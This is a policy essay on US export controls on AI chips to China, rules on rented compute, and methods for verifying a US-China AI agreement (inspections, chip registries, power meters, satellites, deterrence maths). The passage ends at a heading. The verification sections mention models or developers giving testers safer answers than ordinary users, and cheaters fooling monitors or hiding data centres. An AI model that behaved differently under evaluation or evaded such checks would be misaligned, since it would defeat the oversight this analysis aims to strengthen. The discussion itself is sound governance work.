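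Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower chip-to-chip connections. A year later BIS closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which bases its limits on the performance of the chip itself. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main limit as 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip that packs its performance densely enough. The density test stops buyers from wiring together many small chips to match one big one. A lighter tier of controls starts at 2,400.

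Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368.

On 9 April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 chip. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025). By late July the government was reviewing licences again, and in August it announced that it would take 15 per cent of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia's finance chief told investors that no regulation yet required the payment and that the quarter had included no H20 sales to China. Chinese regulators had meanwhile questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors in the chip and discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the following quarter, according to its *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in a market that its chief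 executive, Jensen Huang, put at about $50 billion a year.

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip, which has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule caps sales to China at half of a product's sales to American users and requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips. The government also takes 25 per cent. Because the American constitution forbids taxes on exports, it collects this as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

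### China's reluctance to buy

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 100,000 H200s each, according to Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. But Beijing insisted on approving every purchase itself. In July a senior Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had shipped, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

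In August, ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips each. Beijing wanted them to keep most of the rest outside the mainland, preferably in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough data centre capacity. Tom's Hardware calculates in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* that the 500,000 H200s Nvidia was holding for Chinese customers would need about 625 megawatts, while Hong Kong's 47 data centres have a combined capacity of about 581 megawatts.

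China's planners have the same problem as Washington's. ByteDance wants the best chips it can get now, while the state wants it to buy from Huawei so that Chinese chipmakers grow. In July, before the deliveries, analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) described the planned opening as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips while Beijing continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

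Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without saying why. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The sales were about 2 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that quarter, whereas the weaker H20 had brought in a tenth of the company's total revenue in early 2025. The US government's 25 per cent share of the sales would have come to about $600 million.

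On 19 November Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the licence figures. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department's BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies.

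### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy a chip can rent time on one in another country. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips partly for this reason, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggling another 7 per cent.

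On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will give companies based in China, or in about 20 other restricted countries, access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100s or H200s, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips. Both figures are right, since an H100 or H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a current Blackwell chip has about 36,000.

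The limit is low. An H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, about half its 8-bit speed, so 750 H100s would need more than four years to reach the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Linked data centres count as one, and the rule also applies when somebody else trains a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A Chinese company could perhaps still rent 700 chips in each of several unconnected centres. Those chips would be useful for running finished models but much less useful for training a large one, which needs thousands of chips working closely together.

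Data centres that already exceed the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and the supplier files monthly reports (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). The security rule therefore favours American business, since Microsoft can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. It also formally repeals Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences worldwide and which the Trump administration never enforced.

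The rule may not survive a lawsuit. BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and it had backed a bill to give it authority over such services. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. WilmerHale therefore doubts, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), that BIS has the power to impose the whole rule. BIS also maintains that renting computing power to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which many data centre operators in Johor will not expect.

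BIS described the rule in its press release as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency to say. Treasury Secretary Bessent had also complained that Commerce was slow to act against a suspected smuggler. Trump told reporters there were "two different views", one friendlier and one readier for a confrontation, and that both were acceptable, and the policy does reflect both.

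### What the controls have achieved

Supporters of the controls want to preserve the American lead and keep advanced chips from the Chinese military. The evidence for the lead is fairly good. Goel reports that most Chinese companies still train their models on Nvidia chips, though they increasingly run finished ones on Chinese hardware. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips and failed, according to Tom's Hardware. James (2026) notes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand.

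Critics say the controls cost American companies sales and speed up Chinese self-sufficiency. They can point to Huang's statement that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero, and to Moonshot's K3, a Chinese model that came close to the best American ones in mid-2026. But Beijing kept its market mostly closed to the H200 even after Washington allowed sales, so American controls no longer explain all of the lost sales. China was also pursuing chip independence long before 2022. The controls probably made that effort more urgent, though nobody can say by how many years they sped it up.

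The evidence that the controls hold back the Chinese military is weaker. The 2023 rule refers to chips for AI "used in military applications", but software that recognises a ship from a drone can run on a chip far below any threshold. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of Meta's open Llama models for military use, which required no sale of controlled chips. The controls do more to slow the training of frontier models, which would matter most for planning, intelligence and cyberattacks. Enforcement is also incomplete. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* mentions the discovery of banned Nvidia chips in a data centre used by China Telecom.

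### China's lever

China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" in November and said the rental rule violated understandings between the two countries. Beijing can respond by restricting mineral exports. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, which is used in chips and radar, and about 80 per cent of the world's natural graphite, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Each side has used its controls to respond to the other's, though tariffs were also part of the dispute.

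| Date | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Widens controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Bans sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States |
| April 2025 | Raises tariffs, requires a licence for the H20 | Puts seven rare earths under export control |
| September and October 2025 | Extends its trade blacklist to companies that listed firms own by half or more | Widens the rare-earth controls |
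| November 2025 | Suspends the blacklist extension for a year | Suspends the minerals ban and the October controls for a year |
| November 2026 | Prolongs its suspension to 10 January 2027, restricts rented computing | Prolongs its suspensions to 10 and 27 January 2027, warns of countermeasures |

Restricting mineral exports has worked better for Beijing than any diplomatic protest. It helped make Washington back down in 2025, when American manufacturers began to run short of rare-earth magnets. Even during the truce, exporters need licences and the ban on sales to the American military remains in force, according to Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund in VOA's *China extends suspension of its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Seth (2026) reports in *US-China rare earth clash 2.0?* that in June 2026 China also put ten more American companies on its export control list and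 barred 46 from government procurement.

Beijing did not immediately retaliate for the rental rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that China was keeping the dispute separate from the truce but held on to "a re-escalation switch". Xi also has reasons at home to avoid a fight. A Communist Party congress in 2027 will probably give him a fourth term, and he is still purging senior officials. In Washington, by contrast, members of both parties want tougher controls, and the Republican defeat in November gave them momentum.

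Cutting off mineral exports has a drawback for China, because each cut-off encourages other countries to open their own mines and refineries, much as chip controls encourage Chinese chipmakers.

### Copied models, blocked models and the Nvidia affair

Chip export controls do little to stop a company from distilling an American model, which means training its own model on the American model's outputs. Distillation can save much of the compute and research that the original model needed. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China rejected the accusation.

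American companies routinely distil their own models, and an outsider can't easily tell a customer who asks many questions from a competitor gathering training data. The volume and the fake accounts make Anthropic's complaint plausible, but they don't show how much the Chinese models gained. If the gain was large, the chip controls have protected less of the American lead than their supporters think.

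The administration has also applied export controls to finished models. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models. The suspension was short-lived for most users, but it made Chinese companies' models more appealing because customers can download and keep them.

Many American companies already prefer Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. The Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk in a report on 20 November 2026, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples, according to The Record. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models to replace them. A downloaded model doesn't send its user's data to China by itself, but it could contain flaws that are hard to find. The chairs are asking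 companies to give up a cheaper product for security reasons, much as the chip controls require Nvidia to give up a customer.

The Nvidia affair added an allegation of spying. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reported that Huang resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The New York Times reported that American authorities believe Chinese intelligence recruited the former Megaspeed head. According to RTTNews' *U.S. Blacklists Megaspeed In Nvidia Chip Probe* (2026), Reuters could not verify the claim, China calls it unfounded, and Megaspeed maintains that its business is lawful. Huang also disputes the claim.

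American investigators opened a case on Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, the day Nvidia's board reinstated Huang after lobbying by Trump. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that the listing is a trade measure and doesn't prove a crime, and that Alibaba, whose Singapore subsidiary is on the list, calls the inclusion a mistake.

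The effect of the listing is disputed. Chris McGuire, the former Biden official, says it will barely hinder Megaspeed because Commerce left out a designation that extends the blacklist to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues that a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips made in Taiwan, so the listing should still hinder the company. Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes smugglers are getting Nvidia systems into China, PBS News reported. A Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

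### Military AI and the fear of being slower

A doctrine that covered military AI would affect programmes that both countries are accelerating. The Chinese army's central idea is "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI speeds up reconnaissance, command and attack. The Pentagon's annual reports on China describe a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which Chinese forces would link their sensors, commanders and weapons in one network, use AI and big data to find weak points in American forces, and launch combined strikes on them. In April 2024 Xi created an Information Support Force to run the networks this concept depends on.

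China's army also has a particular reason to want help with command, because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979. Party and military publications have complained for years that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or make operational decisions. Software that recommends a course of action therefore looks attractive. But Chinese defence experts have written about unreliable data, poor testing and the danger of trusting systems nobody understands, and the Party, which insists on controlling the army, has its own reasons to be careful about delegating decisions to software.

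The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted the armed forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of public release, and set up priority projects on drone swarms and on AI agents for managing battles. The strategy accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's refusal to let its models be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. An American official who proposed the same limits to Beijing would be asking China to accept terms that the Pentagon had refused from an American supplier.

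The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine its drone efforts. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop. The command would at least give Chinese officers an obvious counterpart for talks on autonomous weapons, if either military wanted such talks.

Both countries fear being slower because modern weapons leave little time to respond. A missile flying at five times the speed of sound covers 500 kilometres in about five minutes. If a ship's crew spends two of those minutes confirming what the radar shows, it has three left to respond. A rival whose software confirms it in seconds has nearly all five. A navy therefore has reason to use such software if it thinks the other navy might be using it, even if it doesn't think the software judges better than a person. Each country can justify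 removing human checks as defensive, but the other will see it as preparation for an attack.

U.S. chip controls are meant to leave China's military with weaker AI, but they may also make that AI less reliable, because a military that thinks it is behind may field a system before testing it properly. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but the possibility gives Washington a reason to care about the reliability of Chinese military AI as well as its power.

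### Could chips buy commitments on AI?

Washington has already bargained with export controls. In November 2025 it suspended its blacklist extension while China suspended its October rare-earth controls, and both suspensions now end on the same day. It also licenses sales of the H200 in return for a quarter of the price. If Washington will relax controls for money and minerals, it could in principle do so for safety commitments too. For example, it could require Chinese companies that want American chips to test whether their models help with biological weapons and publish the results. American companies would get sales, China would get compute, and both countries would get somewhat safer models. Of the arrangements that the two countries' interests suggest, this is the closest to a working joint doctrine.

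The biggest problem is that Washington couldn't take the chips back if China stopped testing. An H200 keeps working for years after delivery. If all 879,000 approved chips each did 10^15 operations a second, as an H200 does in training, and ran together perfectly, they could reach Biden's 10^26-operation threshold in about 32 hours. It is also unclear whether Washington could keep track of the chips.

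China's reluctance to buy is a second problem. Beijing has left hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, so it would hardly make concessions on AI to get them. It would be more interested in Blackwell chips, but Congress would fight hardest to withhold those. Beijing also could not count on getting them, since the United States blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it by August, allowed H200 sales in January and restricted rentals in November. Sheehan also objects that safety work done in exchange for chips would be half-hearted.

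Rented computing would give Washington more bargaining power than hardware. An operator can cut off a customer in minutes, so Washington could withdraw access as quickly as Beijing could break its promise. The November rule already provides for case-by-case licences, and BIS could attach safety conditions to them without a treaty. China would dislike depending on access that the United States could cut off, and its companies would worry about who could see their work. But those companies were already planning to rent much of their compute abroad on terms that were no better.

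## How compliance with an AI agreement could be checked

A deal that traded computing power for safety commitments would be worth little if neither government could tell whether the other was keeping it. Sacks's objection that "we can't verify" holds for some promises about AI but not all. A joint doctrine could include promises to limit large training runs, test models before release, and keep military decisions under human control.

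The training limit is the easiest to check because a large run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks in a building that uses as much electricity as a small town. Outsiders can photograph the building and, with permission, count the chips. Required model tests leave written reports, and outsiders can sometimes retest the product. Human control of military decisions leaves almost no evidence to check.

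### Testing before release

If both governments promised that their companies would test every frontier model for help with biological weapons before releasing it, each could read the other's published results and put the same questions to the public product. Foreign testers can also download an open-weight model and run every test themselves, as American officials have done with DeepSeek's models. Checking would therefore be easier for the United States, because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones are closed. Chinese testers would depend on access that Washington could cut off, as it did briefly in June 2026.

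Testing the public product also can't reveal a model that a company or an army uses only internally, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. A dishonest developer might recognise the testers and give them safer answers than it gives everyone else. Testers would also see how a model behaves but not why, so they couldn't tell whether somebody had trained its safeguards away or the safeguards had always been weak. Hidden internal models are probably the most serious problem, since companies already use their newest models for their own research.

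A better check would show that the model in use is the one that passed the tests. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. Testers record the model's fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model. The data centre's hardware later reports the fingerprint of whatever model it is running, and the two fingerprints should match.

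Some of the technology for checking compliance already exists. Recent Nvidia chips support confidential computing, which lets approved code run on data that nobody outside the chip can read. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely today. But chipmakers designed confidential computing for ordinary commerce, and Harack is not confident that it would withstand a determined American or Chinese attempt to break it.

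The tests may be a weaker part of verification than access to the models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that the science of evaluating models is at an early stage, so testers may be unable to measure many important properties even if they have the right model and a secure place to examine it. A party that honestly reported the results of a bad test would still comply with the agreement.

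### Human control of military decisions

If China promises that an officer will approve every missile launch, American satellites can photograph the silo and radar can track the missile, but they would record the same thing if a program had given the order. Checking the promise would require examining the software and finding out whether the officer understood what the screen was showing. Even then, engineers could change the software the day after an inspection.

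Outsiders can occasionally prove that no human approved a military action. If a force responds to a cyberattack within a second, nobody had time to approve the response. A ten-minute delay does not show whether anyone approved it, because software can be programmed to wait.

Governments haven't agreed on what inspectors would look for either. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds little clarity on what states mean by "human control", "human in the loop" or "human on the loop". Usually a person in the loop must approve each action, while a person on the loop watches and can step in. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the nuclear powers have held no sustained discussion of how each plans to apply the principle of human control.

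A broader promise would be even harder to check. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The word "informing" covers the warnings a leader relies on, which the Lima statement left out. It also extends the promise to programs that sort satellite data, which no government will let a rival inspect.

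Harack and colleagues examine four ways in which a military could prove that a weapon obeys limits on AI:

- It could open the weapon to a neutral inspector, who would confirm that the AI has no connection to the trigger. The inspector would need to repeat this for every unit, and would learn much else about the design.
- It could show that the weapon's computer is too weak to operate without a person.
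- It could prove that the weapon carries an approved model, which would require new hardware and make software updates very awkward.
- It could log every use of the weapon and release the logs after a war, perhaps years later.

Logging needs the least new technology. As soon as the military made a log, it would hand over a short code computed from it. The code wouldn't reveal the log's contents, but it would no longer match if the military later altered the log. Someone would still have to read the logs to judge whether an officer had been in control, and would learn about tactics, people and equipment by doing so. Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and still only "limited" after five years of serious effort.

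Some experts would therefore give up on checking. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, argues that there would be no simple way to verify promises of human control over nuclear weapons even if every nuclear state made them. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, concludes that governments should restrain themselves rather than rely on mutual agreements to forgo AI in their nuclear forces. By Lin's criteria, AI is less risky if people have time to review its output, if somebody can check the output against a clear right answer, and if the rest of the system still works when the AI fails. Using AI to plan targets in advance meets these criteria better than using it to choose them in real time.

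Both countries could adopt such criteria without inspecting each other, because each would be protecting itself from its own mistakes. That self-interest is also the best reason to expect the Lima pledge to last. But it gives neither side any reassurance about the other, which a government would want in a crisis.

### The size of a forbidden training run

A limit on training would cap the number of operations in any training run. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four published proposals with strict limits, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. How hard the limit is to check depends largely on which number is chosen.

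Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If H100s reach 40 per cent of their full 10^15 operations a second, 10,000 of them do 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A run of 10^25 operations then takes 10^25 / (4 × 10^18) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A run of 10^26, the threshold in Biden's order, takes about 290 days. The table gives the same calculation for smaller and larger sites, assuming about a kilowatt of power for each chip and the equipment around it.

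| H100 chips | Power | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A government that broke a limit on training compute would presumably want its model within a year, before newer ones overtook it. Exceeding a limit of 10^27 operations in that time would take roughly 100,000 H100 chips, which fill a very conspicuous site, while exceeding a limit of 10^24 would take fewer than a hundred.

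The agreement would also have to define a training run. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. This definition is sensible because companies now use a lot of computing power for those later stages. It also gives inspectors more to track, since a company can continue training a model months later and in another building.

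Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, write that inspectors must do three things: check that declared sites comply with the agreement, make sure that every new chip goes to a declared site, and find undeclared sites. They compared eight proposals and found that most dealt mainly with the first task and less with the other two.

### Keeping declared sites honest

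On-site inspection is the simplest method. Inspectors can count the chips, install tamper-proof cameras to make sure none leave, and question the staff. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start inspections immediately. But inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions.

A site could account for its computing much as a company accounts for its money. It would declare every job it ran and how many chip-hours each took, and inspectors would check that the jobs add up to what the site's chips can do. A run of 10^25 operations on H100s at 40 per cent of full speed takes about 7 million chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has about 88 million chip-hours in a year, so a forbidden run could fit into 8 per cent of them, and inspectors would have to account for more than 92 per cent to rule it out. A run of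 10^26 operations would take 69 million chip-hours, or 79 per cent of the year's total, so inspectors could rule it out by accounting for a little over a fifth. A limit of 10^26 operations is therefore far easier to check at a declared site than a limit of 10^25.

Inspectors could check a site's declarations by rerunning a random sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results with the site's records. The site would save its code, data and intermediate results. Before learning which jobs the inspectors will choose, it would give them codes computed from those records, which would reveal any later changes. If 8 per cent of the declared jobs are false and a rerun always exposes a false one, 30 reruns have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one, since 1 − 0.92^30 is about 0.92.

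In practice, large AI systems don't give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors must allow for small differences when they rerun a site's computations. A cheating site would try to invent records that pass the rerun. Inspectors also need to do the reruns in a data centre that both governments trust with the site's secrets.

Chips could do some of the checking continuously by keeping a signed record of what they run, which Baker and colleagues expect would leave the smallest margin of error. But neither American nor Chinese officials would trust a monitoring feature inside the other country's chips, such as Huawei's or Nvidia's, and nobody can inspect an entire finished advanced chip without destroying it. New features would also take several years to reach a large share of the world's chips.

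Devices outside the chip avoid some of these problems. A network tap copies the data that chips exchange, and a power meter records how much power they draw, which indicates how heavily they are being used. Engineers from both countries could design such devices together and have them made in older factories that both sides can watch. Harack and colleagues think a concentrated effort might produce them in as little as several months, though they are unsure how costly and difficult it would be to install them widely.

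Scher and Thiergart favour a blunter measure that requires no access to code. Groups of 128 chips could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with anything outside it. Each group could then run a finished model for customers, but the chips could not train a large one efficiently.

### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track than almost any other part of AI because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten add that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A registry could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared site.

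A server could also estimate roughly where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Because nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away. This shows whether a chip is in Malaysia or Norway without revealing the building. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location.

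The American chip industry's dominance does not make an agreement with China as easy to check as it might seem, because Beijing would have to accept a count kept by a company in Taiwan and let foreigners into the Chinese factories that make Huawei's chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States produces 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, so for now a poor count of Chinese-made chips would leave only a small gap in verification.

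Smuggled chips would be more embarrassing to declare. An honest Chinese declaration would include Nvidia chips that American law forbids Chinese companies to own, so China would be admitting to smuggling. Washington would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for what the first declaration revealed, and Congress would strongly oppose that.

### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has located sites that house about 3 million of them, or 15 per cent, using permits, company documents and satellite images. It looked only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the rest belong to smaller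 companies or to owners it could not identify. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips might still be unaccounted for after a thorough search. A million H100s working together could finish a 10^26 training run in three days, though the unaccounted-for chips are probably spread across many owners and places.

Satellites detect data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers or large chillers, which look too big for such a small building. A 1-megawatt site needs only the kind of rooftop chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and a hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container. One researcher's image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellites as unreliable below 10 megawatts, but concede that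 the figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Those figures assume that nobody is hiding the site. If a government were hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Under a 10^26 limit, such a site could finish a forbidden run in one to ten months. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should rely mainly on tracking chips and use searches for secret buildings as a backup.

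Building permits, electricity records, sales documents and defectors can each reveal a site that satellites miss. A large project also needs many staff, any of whom might talk. Many of the chips that Chinese companies use are in Malaysia or Singapore, so those governments would also have to open their records, and an agreement between only the United States and China couldn't require them to.

### How ready the tools are

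On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies said in a public statement that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". Fortune (2026) reported that they asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to build those tools. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

In August, IFP estimated that barely 50 people worldwide were working on technical verification, even by an optimistic measure. Most of the promising ideas didn't yet have a working prototype.

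A few companies have started building systems to check compliance. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its pilot system for rerunning declared work, which combines network taps with a rack of H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing has fitted monitoring equipment to servers with H100s, and a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results even when the equipment fails, which makes the project more credible than most. These are the developers' own descriptions, and one rack is far smaller than a site with 100,000 chips.

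| Tool | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | How many chips a site has | Now | Can't see what the chips compute |
| Chip registry | Where new chips went | Feasible now for TSMC's chips | Older and smuggled chips |
| Power meters and network taps | Whether activity matches the declaration | Pilots, then months to years | Cheaters may learn to fool them |
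| Records kept by the chip | What code ran | Partly available, years for new features | Each side distrusts the other's chips |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a declared job was real | Pilots | Needs a data centre both sides trust |
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 MW | Now | Small or hidden sites |
| Whistleblowers and spies | Almost anything | Now | Nobody can count on them |

Harack and colleagues judge that governments can't verify rules about computing in data centres today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments don't need to wait. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's AI companies, with read-only access to code, messages, experiment logs and computing records. Companies already keep most of these records, so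 the inspectors would need no new technology.

IFP agrees that governments could make a reliable agreement now only with intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections or shutting data centres down, but it doubts that these measures are acceptable. So the disagreement is mostly about politics. If both governments were frightened enough, they could check compliance with a training limit next year, but they would have to give up more secrecy than either would consider today.

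### When checking deters

Checks don't have to catch every violation, only enough of them to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the other side catches it, and let *p* be the probability that the other side does. The expected return from cheating is (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Cheating doesn't pay when this is less than zero, which means *G* < *p*(*G* + *L*), or

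*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*).

Suppose the gain from undetected cheating, *G*, is 3. If a caught cheater loses only 1, the probability of detection, *p*, must exceed 3/4 to deter cheating. If the loss is 9, *p* needs to exceed only 1/4, so a severe penalty can make up for mediocre satellite monitoring.

The loss *L* depends on what the other government is willing to do. Washington could cut off rented computing and Beijing could stop mineral exports, but each government would also hurt its own companies. A president who wanted to protect a trade truce might overlook a violation, especially an ambiguous one. If the cheater expects that, *L* is close to zero and *p* has to be close to 1.

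A cheater will also choose the path with the lowest risk of detection. Suppose inspectors would catch 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 20 per cent at hidden ones. The cheater would use a hidden site, so *p* is 0.2, and with *G* at 3 and *L* at 9 the expected gain from cheating is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 9 = 0.6. Better cameras at the declared sites wouldn't change this. A whistleblower programme with an independent 15 per cent chance of exposing a hidden site would raise *p* to 1 − 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.32, which makes cheating a losing choice. Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers of checks for this reason.

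The formula assumes that a caught cheater loses what it gained, but a government that has finished training a model can probably keep it, whatever the penalty. Cheating then leaves the government worse off on average only if *pL* > *G*. With *L* at 9, *p* must exceed one third, and with *L* at 1 no probability is high enough. Inspectors therefore need to find a forbidden run before it ends, and a long run gives them more time. If they have an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting a run each month, they will catch a one-month run 10 per cent of the time and a ten-month run 65 per cent of the time.

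False alarms weaken deterrence too. If inspectors wrongly accuse an innocent government with probability *f*, then even a government that complies faces an expected loss of *fL*, so *p* must exceed (*G* + *fL*)/(*G* + *L*). With *G* at 3, *L* at 9 and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, the threshold rises from 25 to 32.5 per cent. Nobody knows the real values of these numbers, and the two governments would probably disagree about them.

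### Secrecy and sovereignty

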